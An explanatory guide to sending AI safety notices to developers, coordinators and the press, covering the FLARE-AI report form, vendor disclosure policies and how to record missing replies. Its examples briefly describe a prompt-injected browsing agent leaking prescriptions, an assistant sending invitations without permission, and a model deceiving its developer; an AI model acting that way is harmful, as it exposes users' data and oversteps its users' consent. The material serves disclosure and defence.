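# Written notices of AI safety concerns to companies, researchers and the press, and how missing replies are documented

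## What a safety notice is, who sends it and who receives it

A safety notice is a written, dated message that tells a named recipient about a specific safety problem with an AI system. Employees and contractors of AI companies, outside researchers and ordinary users send these notices to the companies that develop the systems, independent researchers who can check the claim, coordinators (third parties that pass reports between finders and developers), journalists and public authorities. Senders often get an automated reply or no reply, and it is easy to misdescribe either outcome.

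In an invented example, a pharmacist who tests chatbots in her spare time finds that one of them stops warning about a dangerous dose of a common painkiller once a conversation passes forty messages. On 3 March she e-mails the developer's published safety address with a transcript and the steps to repeat the fault. Two minutes later she gets an automated message with a ticket number. This is an acknowledgement, a reply that only confirms receipt. She writes again on 2 April, and by 30 April nobody has written back. A substantive response would accept, dispute, explain or fix the problem, or give reasons for refusing. Her case on 30 April is a non-response, which means that a notice sent to a working channel has received no substantive response by a stated date.

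The practice combines two older ones. In software vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a security hole usually tells the developer privately first and sets a date for publication, which gives a finder outside the company leverage. In employment whistleblowing, a worker reports wrongdoing and relies on a statute that forbids the employer to retaliate. Employees need this protection because they have usually signed a confidentiality agreement.

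### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI problems and defines four terms. A flaw, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It need not involve bad intent or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability are both defined as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, mostly for threats to software.

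In practice the presence of an attacker does most of the sorting. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built opens by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. (It also asks about child sexual abuse material. A yes there takes the reporter out of the ordinary form and towards the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.)

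The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event that leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that is only potentially harmful. An AI agent that breaks its operator's rules without hurting anyone has therefore caused an incident by Longpre and colleagues' definition, but at most a hazard by the OECD's.

The choice of label matters because it affects who the notice is sent to. With small changes, the pharmacist's discovery could fit any of the four labels.

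The chatbot's behavior can be called a flaw because it breaks the developer's own policy on medical warnings. If the developer were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, she would report it by e-mail. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* directs safety issues and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to an e-mail address, and security vulnerabilities to a form on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) adds another form, for jailbreaks that work across many harmful queries and draw out information on biological threats. Anthropic commits to acknowledging submissions within three business days, but only in a policy on technical vulnerabilities that excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers. The company sets no deadline for answering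 mail to the safety address.

The pharmacist's report describes a hazard, because nobody has yet taken the dose, and developers' forms are poorly suited to hazards. Longpre and colleagues looked at four forms (one from Anthropic, one from Google, two from OpenAI) and recorded none as accepting them. Those that do are mostly public databases, such as the AI Incident Database. OpenAI (2026) partly addresses this with its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of safety risks even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The pharmacist's report might qualify on those grounds.

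If text hidden on a web page can hijack the chatbot's browsing agent and make it leak a user's prescriptions, that is a vulnerability, because an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI accepts such reports under the same safety programme, provided the attack works at least half the time.

Finally, suppose a user has swallowed the dose and gone to hospital. That is an incident, and the AI Incident Database accepts it. California's Office of Emergency Services is another matter. Under the state statute, in the text that CounselStack reproduces, any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to that office. The term is narrow, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It covers these events:

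- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, that ends in death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
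- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially raises catastrophic risk.

One patient in hospital after bad advice almost certainly falls outside all of them.

A fault that appears in several companies' models can easily lead to several notices, each with its own label, date and reply. Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. Recipients also differ in what they can do. Only the developer can change the model, but a coordinator can reach several developers at once, an independent researcher can repeat the test, and a journalist can publish. A public authority may investigate, although the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Office of Emergency Services has clear powers to make a company change anything.

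### Who sends notices

Employees and contractors can know things that nobody outside the company can, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, whether the company followed its own safety framework, and whether a serious incident went unreported. They also have the most to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

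Ordinary whistleblower law would have helped him little, because it protects people who report violations of the law. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, closes part of this gap for employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, it leaves out contractors. AI companies often hire them for the work that turns up safety problems. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are covered. The law doesn't protect outside firms that evaluate models either.

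A US federal bill would cover contractors, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in early November. British law already covers agency workers and trainees. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the British government is consulting on whether to add some self-employed people and whether the statutory list of wrongdoing covers the risks of AI.

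Some employees will prefer not to give their names. New York's attorney general accepts anonymous complaints from AI workers and others through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity lowers the risk of retaliation, but a sender who leaves no way to write back can infer almost nothing from the lack of a reply.

Outside researchers know the version of the product that the public uses. They can reproduce a fault many times and check whether rival systems have it too, but they cannot see whether the developer already knows about it. HackerOne has a "duplicate" state for reports of issues that someone else has already filed or the company's own team has already found.

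Researchers who report safety concerns risk legal threats and the loss of their accounts. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned federal agencies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* that researchers who fear legal reprisal may choose not to report. Many AI companies also discourage outside testing through legal restrictions, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Researchers are usually protected by a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, offers sample wording in which the supplier treats good-faith research as authorised and agrees not to pursue legal action over it.

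The protection such a promise offers depends on its scope. Anthropic makes one, but it decides who acted in good faith and limits the promise to research done under the same policy that excludes adversarial testing of its models, so someone in the pharmacist's position could not be sure that it covered her.

An ordinary user usually knows about only one conversation, but may be the only witness to the harm that followed. This evidence is valuable but hard to use. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it. Someone who used the chatbot inside another company's app may not know whose model it was. Users risk little beyond their account and the privacy of anything they attach. They also have little special protection, because whistleblower statutes cover people at work and safe harbours cover people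 who deliberately test systems. Anthropic opens its safety address to Claude users as well as researchers. Even so, Stanford HAI reports that well-meaning users struggle to notify developers of flaws and find it even harder to get them dealt with.

### The states of a notice

Software security has terms for what happens to a report. *Vultron Process Models*, from CERT/CC, a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how a recipient handles one. The recipient receives the report, judges it valid or invalid, accepts it for work or defers it, and eventually closes it. The recipient may later decide that an invalid report is valid, or return to a deferred one. CERT/CC's *Message Types* separates the acknowledgement from the messages that tell the sender the report is valid, accepted or deferred, so acknowledging a report does not imply agreeing with it.

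Those states are internal to the recipient's organisation, so a sender learns of them only if someone tells her. A list she can apply herself has to start from what she receives.

| State of the notice | What the sender has in hand |
|---|---|
| Not delivered | A bounce message, or a web form that failed |
| Delivered | Confirmation that the server or form took the message, but no sign that anyone opened it |
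| Acknowledged by machine | An automatic reply, often with a ticket number |
| Acknowledged by a person | A few lines from an employee, with nothing on the content |
| Classified | A label or a queue, such as "duplicate" or "out of scope" |
| Partly answered | A reply to some of her points and none to the rest |
| Refused with reasons | A decision not to act, with the grounds for it |
| Resolved | Word of a fix, or an explanation that she accepts |
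| Unanswered | No substantive response by a date she has written down |

Some of these categories overlap. The pharmacist's notice has been acknowledged automatically and, from 30 April, also counts as unanswered. If a message bounces, it cannot count as unanswered because it was not delivered, and she has to find another address and restart the waiting period.

Replies that only give a report a status can be hard to classify. CERT/CC's *Submitting a case* explains that someone who reports to CERT/CC gets an e-mail with a report number, and the submission is then marked "Pending". This only confirms receipt. A bare "not applicable" on HackerOne shows that somebody has made a decision, but the sender still cannot tell why. HackerOne asks security teams to describe why a report was invalid. A team that does so has refused with reasons, which is a substantive response, so recording it as silence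 would be inaccurate.

### "Ignored" and "no reply received"

Suppose the pharmacist now posts online that the developer ignored her. She is claiming that someone received her notice, understood it and chose not to act on it, though she cannot see what happened at the developer. CERT/CC uses "ignore" in much the same way. Its informal notes on managing cases pair "Ignore" with the recipient deferring a case, which in its model can happen only after the recipient has judged the report valid.

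She has no evidence of any such decision. Her message may be in a customer-support queue; CISA and its partners advise companies to keep vulnerability reports out of those queues because staff may overlook or undervalue them. It may be moving between teams, as at OpenAI, where staff may reroute reports between the safety and security programmes. The developer may also have fixed the fault without telling anyone, which security people call a silent fix. In that case she could still accurately write "no reply received by 30 April", but not "ignored".

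The pharmacist's entry should read: "Sent 3 March to the published safety address; automated acknowledgement the same day; reminder sent 2 April; no substantive response received by 30 April." She can check every part of this, because she knows the address worked, has looked in her spam folder, and set a date and kept to it. CERT/CC similarly calls a vendor that has stopped answering "non-responsive", which describes the state of the correspondence without suggesting a motive. The drawback is that a developer whose staff read the notice and set it aside gets the same entry as one whose filter blocked it. Someone with access to the developer's ticket log or internal mail could tell which happened, but the pharmacist cannot.

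## What a written notice contains

A recipient can only answer the content of a notice if the sender has put some in. Take an invented case with a fault that hurts nobody. Tern Assistant is an AI model inside a calendar program, and one of its users writes to the company that makes it:

> Your AI is out of control. It keeps sending things to people without permission. I've complained before and you clearly don't care. This is dangerous. Fix it or I'll go public.

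There is a real fault behind this, but an employee who opens the message cannot tell which product the man uses, what it sent, or to whom. The most helpful thing she can send back is a list of questions. On 11 June 2026 he tries again:

> Subject: Tern Assistant sends invitations without asking
>
> On 9 June 2026 I asked Tern Assistant 4.2 (web app, paid plan, UK) to draft a meeting invitation "as soon as possible". It sent the invitation straight away, although according to your help page it always asks first. On 10 June I repeated the request in 20 new conversations, using my own second address, and it sent the invitation without asking in 6 of them. I have kept the wording, screenshots and session links for all 20. The harm so far is small, in that colleagues get invitations that nobody has checked. I suspect the assistant takes "as soon as possible" as permission to send, but I have not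 tested that. Please tell me by 1 July whether you can reproduce this, and whether you will change the assistant or the help page. If you have not answered by then, I will post this description on my blog. So far I have told only my office's IT manager.

### What each change does

A written notice gives the AI product's name, version, access route and country, rather than just calling it "your AI". These details are needed because people can use one model in many ways. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available on Anthropic's website, through an API (a connection for programmers) or inside other companies' products. The country matters because the developer's legal duties may depend on it. A sender who cannot find the version should say so, since a wrong guess leads staff to test the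 wrong model.

The dates in a notice partly make up for a missing or outdated version number. A company can update a model on its own servers without users noticing, and the fault may be impossible to reproduce after a fix. Staff can use the date to work out which version was running, and a session link to find the conversation in their logs.

The user replaces "out of control", which is a judgement, with a description of what the assistant did and what the help page had led him to expect. He needs both because the employee may not know whether the designers meant the assistant to send immediately. Academic researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues wanted report forms to have room for both expected and observed behaviour.

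Replacing "keeps sending" with "6 times in 20" may be the change that helps most. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so a developer who tries once and sees nothing wrong has learned little. If the true rate is 30%, five attempts will all look normal about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An employee who doesn't know the rate could easily stop after five and write back "cannot reproduce". Twenty attempts measure the rate only roughly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%, but that is enough for the developer to decide how many times to try.

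He lists his evidence but doesn't attach all of it, and it contains nobody else's data because he tested on his own second address. A sender who does attach files should first make sure that she may lawfully hold and send them, and should then describe each one. Security researchers who tried an early version of the FLARE-AI form asked to be able to describe their attachments.

A user who replaces "This is dangerous" with a description of the nuisance to colleagues makes a claim that is easier to believe and tells the company who is affected. The smaller claim may also understate the problem, since the user sees one office and the company may have a million customers. Longpre and colleagues first used a single severity scale, then split it into harm to the individual and harm to society after researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation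 and be severe across many.

He states his theory about "as soon as possible" separately from what he saw, and admits that he has not tested it. If he had written "your assistant ignores its safety check when users are in a hurry", the company could have shown that hurry was not the cause and closed the report without fixing the fault. People outside a company can rarely know whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions caused a behaviour.

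Two questions replaced "Fix it," and an employee can answer each in one line. The second lets the company choose how to remove the mismatch, since correcting the help page would also work.

"Or I'll go public" was a threat with no date. In the new version, he gives a date and states what he will publish, where, and on what condition. He can later record "no substantive response by 1 July", which would mean little if the company had never known about the deadline. Organisations that send many notices can publish their rule once and link to it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits it to warning developers before it publishes serious security vulnerabilities that it finds while evaluating AI systems, and distinguishes these from flaws in a model's behaviour.

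The company can see from the line about the IT manager who else may already be acting on the problem. Vulnerability coordinators asked Longpre and colleagues for a field on whether and how the sender has reported the flaw elsewhere, so that two organisations do not unknowingly duplicate work. The notice no longer includes "I've complained before" only because the user kept no record of the complaint. With a date and a ticket number, that would have been one of the most useful lines in the notice.

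### The 2025 proposal for a standard report

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told Stanford HAI that people who found flaws in AI systems either e-mailed the developer and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media, and that neither reliably got the flaw fixed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, proposes a standard report. It recommends that the AI field copy three conventions from software security: outside evaluators submit flaw reports, developers run programmes to receive them, and developers offer safe harbour to the people who send them.

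The report resembles a software bug report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* lists the required contents: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to deal with first. The form fills in some fields automatically, and others are optional. For flaws in a model's output, the paper also recommends reporting how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, as the user's 6 in 20 does on a small scale.

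Some of these ideas had already been tried at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference. Organisers gave participants documents explaining what a model was for and what was in scope. Participants prepared statistically valid reports on its flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes about them. Longpre and colleagues count the event as evidence that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. We can learn little from it about notices sent to a developer's safety address, where there is no panel to settle disputes and the sender may not know what is in scope.

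Longpre and Appel want developers to provide an interface through which an anonymous sender can stay in touch while staff reproduce and fix the reported flaw. They complain that many companies offer only an e-mail address. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, from data suppliers to app makers, and set a delay before the public learned of sensitive flaws.

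### What the FLARE-AI survey found

FLARE-AI, the 2026 successor to that proposal, is both a study of existing reporting systems and a new form. Longpre and colleagues looked at twelve widely differing systems: the four developers' forms, three public databases of AI failures, and systems from CERT/CC, CISA, the research organisation MITRE, the OECD and Mozilla's bug bounty platform 0DIN.

| Feature | Across the twelve systems |
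|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | 3 |
| Have a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinate with other organisations | 8 |
| Required fields | from 4 (OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd) to as many as 20 (CISA) |
| Total fields | from 7 (the same OpenAI form) to 53 (MITRE) |

The figure for coordination includes any system whose operator has a process for sharing reports with others, and three of the eight systems are developers' forms. Having such a process does not guarantee that anyone besides the operator will see a sender's notice.

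Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordinating bodies. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, bug bounty platforms and policy organisations. Most of the 32 organisations were North American or European. The experts saw prototypes of the form and answered questions about them, and the security researchers among them used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. The form is meant for everyday users too, but the list of people consulted has no category for them.

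Longpre and colleagues identify five design problems from their survey and interviews. First, people cannot find the reporting channels or learn how they work. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any. Second, scope is inconsistent. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and different systems categorise harms differently. Third, forms collect inconsistent information and often miss details that a developer needs. Most ask for the model's name and leave the rest to an open text box, if they have one. Fourth, recipients rarely pass reports on, so senders have to do it themselves. Fifth, few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

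Recipients and coordinators called it critical to know whether the sender has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a place for this. The twenty-nine kinds of information that the survey covered do not include a date by which the sender wants a reply. Anyone who uses these forms and wants to be able to document a missing reply later has to write that date in the description.

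### The form and its routing

The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. The sender first answers questions about harm and bad intent, which determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. In the second step, she identifies the affected system and can also give her contact details. The next steps cover the kind of harm, the description, how to reproduce the flaw, the evidence, the policies it may breach and the sender's plans for publishing. In the last step, she downloads the report and chooses who should get it.

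After the consultation, Longpre and colleagues changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the sender were confessing to something. They moved the questions about harm ahead of the free description so that the questions would guide what people wrote. Because people had to pick a wrong answer when they didn't know the model, the form gained an "unknown" option. They also dropped "real-world" from the question about incidents, which now asks whether harm has already occurred.

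The software's main novelty is routing: it uses the reporter's answers to suggest recipients, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, or an incident database if someone has been harmed. It saves the report in a machine-readable format and can also convert it into the formats that some recipients already use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms.

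The system went live on 1 July 2026, but only as a demonstration. Anyone can complete a report and download it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the system delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the sender gets a file and a list of suitable recipients. CERT/CC appears to be one of the working routes. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a link from FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles vulnerability reports. CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. The university's account seems to imply that the other routes work too, but the developers' own description of the demo is safer to rely on. Because selecting a company may not send it the report, it is worth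 confirming that the report was delivered before counting the days without a reply.

Longpre and colleagues' early evidence covers how people file reports, such as where a term confused them, but not whether recipients reply. They leave the effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to later research. FLARE-AI's design includes a way for recipients to send status updates to the sender, but nobody has published figures on its use. The system also keeps no central copy of reports by default, so a sender who wants proof of what she sent has to save the file. Security researchers warned that reports differing only in the wording of a prompt might flood the system, and El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists have similar doubts about filtering out irrelevant submissions.

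### Short forms and long ones

People who send reports want a shorter form than people who receive them do. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting at all. Developers said, in effect, that reports with too little detail take up time they may not have. They also wanted fixed categories that software can sort, while senders wanted room to describe problems that fit none of them.

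Longer forms do not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields and collects eight of the twenty-nine kinds of information in the survey, while its security form collects eleven kinds with seven fields. MITRE's 53 fields cover nineteen kinds, fewer than the OECD's framework covers with 29 fields.

FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields. It shows people only the questions that fit their earlier answers, and it uses those answers to suggest relevant policies and recipients. This design lets it collect 22 kinds of information, more than any other system in the survey, though people may not supply them all. Only six fields are required: the system, a classification, a description, the type of harm, the time and an identifier for the sender. Steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence and any count of how often it happens are optional, so the angry first message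 about Tern Assistant would nearly meet the requirements if it included a product name and a date.

Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back for more information, which works only if the sender left an address and somebody at the company has time to write. Otherwise, a short report can go unanswered whatever its merits. No published trial has compared how many people finish the short and long versions, or how often each leads to a fix.

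A sender can avoid most of the problem by putting the details an engineer needs to repeat the test in a separate file, so that the message holds what an employee needs to decide whether to read on. The Tern notice does this with its twenty session links. The sender should still put the request and the reply date in the message, because the person who opens it may never open the file.

### Concerns that no test can reproduce

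Some concerns cannot be reproduced by rerunning a prompt. A contractor may doubt that her client monitors its model as promised, or an outside researcher may suspect that a company skipped part of its safety testing. Forms designed for reporting faulty outputs are poorly suited to such concerns, but four of the kinds of information in the survey by Longpre and colleagues still apply: the policy at issue, what should have happened, how the sender found out, and her connection to the system.

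In another invented case, a company's published safety framework promises that a person will review every monitoring alert within 24 hours, but a weekend contractor believes this is not happening. She could write that the framework of 2 March promises review within 24 hours, that she worked the weekend shifts from 9 to 24 May, that she saw no reviewer on any of them, and that the Saturday alerts she checked on Monday afternoons were still unopened. An accusation without such details, such as "Your monitoring is a sham", would not help her.

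Instead of reproduction steps, the notice refers to a record that the company can look up. The contractor asks the company to compare the time of each alert on those three weekends with the time of its first review. If the reviews happened, the log will include them and she was wrong. If the company keeps no such log, she can ask how it checks that it is meeting its own deadline.

She should also sort her statements by how she knows them. She saw the unopened alerts herself. If a colleague told her that the weekend post has been vacant since April, that is hearsay until the colleague confirms it. She should leave out her guess that management left the post empty to save money. If she can think of an innocent explanation, she should include it, because doing so saves an exchange of letters. For example, reviewers in another country may be using a tool that she can't see. If the supporting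 documents are confidential, she can identify them by title and date without attaching them.

An outsider has less evidence to work with, usually only what the company has published. Good evidence includes a missed commitment, such as a safety report promised for March and still unreleased in June, or two documents that describe the same test differently. Someone who only has a sense that the company is careless should instead ask questions, such as whether a person reviews these alerts, how quickly, and where that is written down.

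A notice of this sort is still harder for a third party to check than the one about Tern Assistant. If the company denies the fault, anyone with an account can repeat the calendar test, but only the company, or an authority that can demand its records, can open the review log. If the company replies that its monitoring works as described, the contractor has a substantive response but cannot tell whether it is true.

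## How AI developers receive and sort outside reports

A report to a large developer usually arrives in an inbox or on a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Software sends an automatic reply. Staff then check whether the report is in scope, try to reproduce the problem, rate its severity, look for a team responsible for it, fix it and reply to the sender. A report can stall at any of these steps without anyone deciding to ignore it.

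### From the inbox to the reply

The notice about Tern Assistant, the invented calendar program that sends invitations without asking, may never reach the right inbox, because companies move their reporting channels. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent reporters to a new public bounty, though it kept working through the reports it already had. Anthropic asks people in the new bounty's terms to e-mail safety concerns to a model bug bounty address. Its policy page, last updated in February 2025, lists a different address, for user safety. Both may reach the same people, but a sender cannot tell, so she could write to both and mention this in each message.

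Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three days but does not specify that a person will write the reply. Such a promise adds little if an automatic message can fulfil it. One report to OpenAI in 2025 went 48 days without a human reply.

Next, someone checks the report against the programme's scope. In its general reward rules as of February 2025, Google warns that its staff can answer only technical vulnerability reports, and directs people with other bugs to its help centres. If Tern's maker had the same rule, the user might hear nothing just because he had picked the wrong form. A programme for safety problems might not take his report either. If a harmful action by one of its AI agents is not on its list, OpenAI accepts a report of it only if the report indicates plausible and material harm. A few unchecked invitations would probably not meet that standard.

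If the report is in scope, staff try to reproduce the fault. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, explains why even a well-written report with a screen recording sometimes isn't enough. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, and further training can make a fault disappear and come back. When an attempt fails, staff don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the Tern user's reported rate of 6 in 20 is right, nine tries are enough.

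A low severity rating can delay a report that everyone accepts as valid. Suppose a team can handle 50 reports a week and receives 60, 45 of them urgent. It handles all the urgent reports and five of the others, so ten minor reports join the backlog every week. The Tern notice could stay in that backlog indefinitely, although nobody rejected it.

Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the problem. The engineers who wrote a faulty login page would fix it, but it is less clear who should fix an assistant that tends to read "as soon as possible" as permission to send. The calendar team could add a confirmation step, or the people who trained the model could change its behaviour. If Tern's maker rents the model from another company, those people work elsewhere, and each company may assume that the other is dealing with the report.

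A fix can take a long time. In the terms of its security bounty (undated, but online in November 2025), OpenAI says that model safety issues are not discrete bugs it can fix directly and often need substantial research. An improvement may arrive months later with a new model, without anyone connecting it to the user's message.

OpenAI (2025), in its policy of 20 November 2025 on assigning public catalogue numbers to vulnerabilities, commits to sharing progress when there is something noteworthy to share. Under a policy like this, a sender may hear nothing for weeks even though the company is working on the report.

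### What 264 vendors publish

Many companies that sell AI products have no public channel for receiving outside reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. The three researchers work at the University of Edinburgh, and the study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

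The researchers took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact. They found 168 documents and sorted the contents under fifteen headings, such as scope and safe harbour. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI risks, and the researchers coded 422 passages from those companies' policies by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 of these passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

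Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel, not even an e-mail address for security. Another 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI risks and only 8% had no channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some channels, but a sender would probably miss them too.

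The next table gives the number of times that the policies put a problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
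| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and leave out every company that doesn't mention the problem, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports that someone can reach data or functions they shouldn't, but they often refuse reports about what a model writes. The most common reasons for refusal were that the problem had too little demonstrable impact (eight companies) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility. The pharmacist whose chatbot stopped warning about a dangerous dose would be reporting harmful output, which more policies exclude than accept.

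Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors as proactive about AI vulnerabilities, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group consists of the 96 companies without a reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports about it. One such vendor, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw.

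The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all from before 2025 and involving vendors in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about such problems. The researchers also compared the policies with academic articles from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (260 articles according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section). More than half dealt with technical attacks on models, such as extracting them or poisoning their training data. The policies resemble this research more closely than they resemble the incidents, but they came later. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to put such attacks explicitly in scope, in 2023.

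The mismatch may come partly from the data. The incident database relies heavily on press reports, which tend to cover misinformation, while security conferences tend to cover technical flaws. Companies may also deal with content problems outside their vulnerability policies. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through dedicated safety reporting channels, but don't argue that bounties should cover them.

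### The policies of individual developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all separate security bugs from other safety problems and promise more to people who report security bugs. Each date in the table is the policy's date or, if the policy is undated, the date of the version described.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for security bugs | Bounty on Bugcrowd (November 2025) | Bounty on HackerOne (7 May 2026) | Several reward programmes, one of them for AI products (6 October 2025) |
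| Channel for other safety reports | Safety bounty for some abuse risks (25 March 2026); feedback form for model behaviour (November 2025) | E-mail (14 February 2025; 7 May 2026); separate forms for some jailbreaks | Feedback tool in the product (6 October 2025) |
| First reply on security bugs | Aims for 3 business days (20 November 2025) | 3 business days (7 May 2026) | "Promptly" (February 2025) |
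| First reply on other safety reports | No number of days | No number of days | No number of days |
| Publication of security bugs | After OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days (November 2025) | After Anthropic confirms in writing, with no target date (7 May 2026) | After reasonable notice (late 2024) |

OpenAI sets a three-day target in a policy that excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour, and it encourages people to report those through other channels. The target is therefore no more use to the pharmacist than Anthropic's promise.

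Google's feedback tool records details that its safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They don't mention any reply to the user. Someone who reports a fault this way should keep a dated screenshot, because they may have no sent message to point to later. Google's reward programme for AI products is no substitute, because prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

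Other large developers make similar distinctions. Piao and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Amazon regarded some content problems as questions of responsible AI use without a clear security impact, and Meta excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce consistently. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws and had changed its terms on AI more often than any other vendor in the study.

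Some developers pay for jailbreaks through closed programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications from people who want to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five questions on biological safety. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), put all findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. A participant bound by those terms probably could not publish the fact that OpenAI had not replied to her.

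The ordinary terms on publication can also cause trouble when a company doesn't reply. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell the public or any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. Read literally, this would keep a researcher who never hears back from ever publishing or taking the problem to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Anthropic probably doesn't intend an indefinite ban, since it adds that it fully supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Setting a date after which permission is automatic would remove the ambiguity.

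OpenAI "aims" to authorise release within 90 days of receiving a report, but does not commit to that deadline. Google, whose slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", leaves decisions about disclosure to the researcher. It asks for reasonable notice and withholds the reward from anyone who publishes before it has had time to fix the problem.

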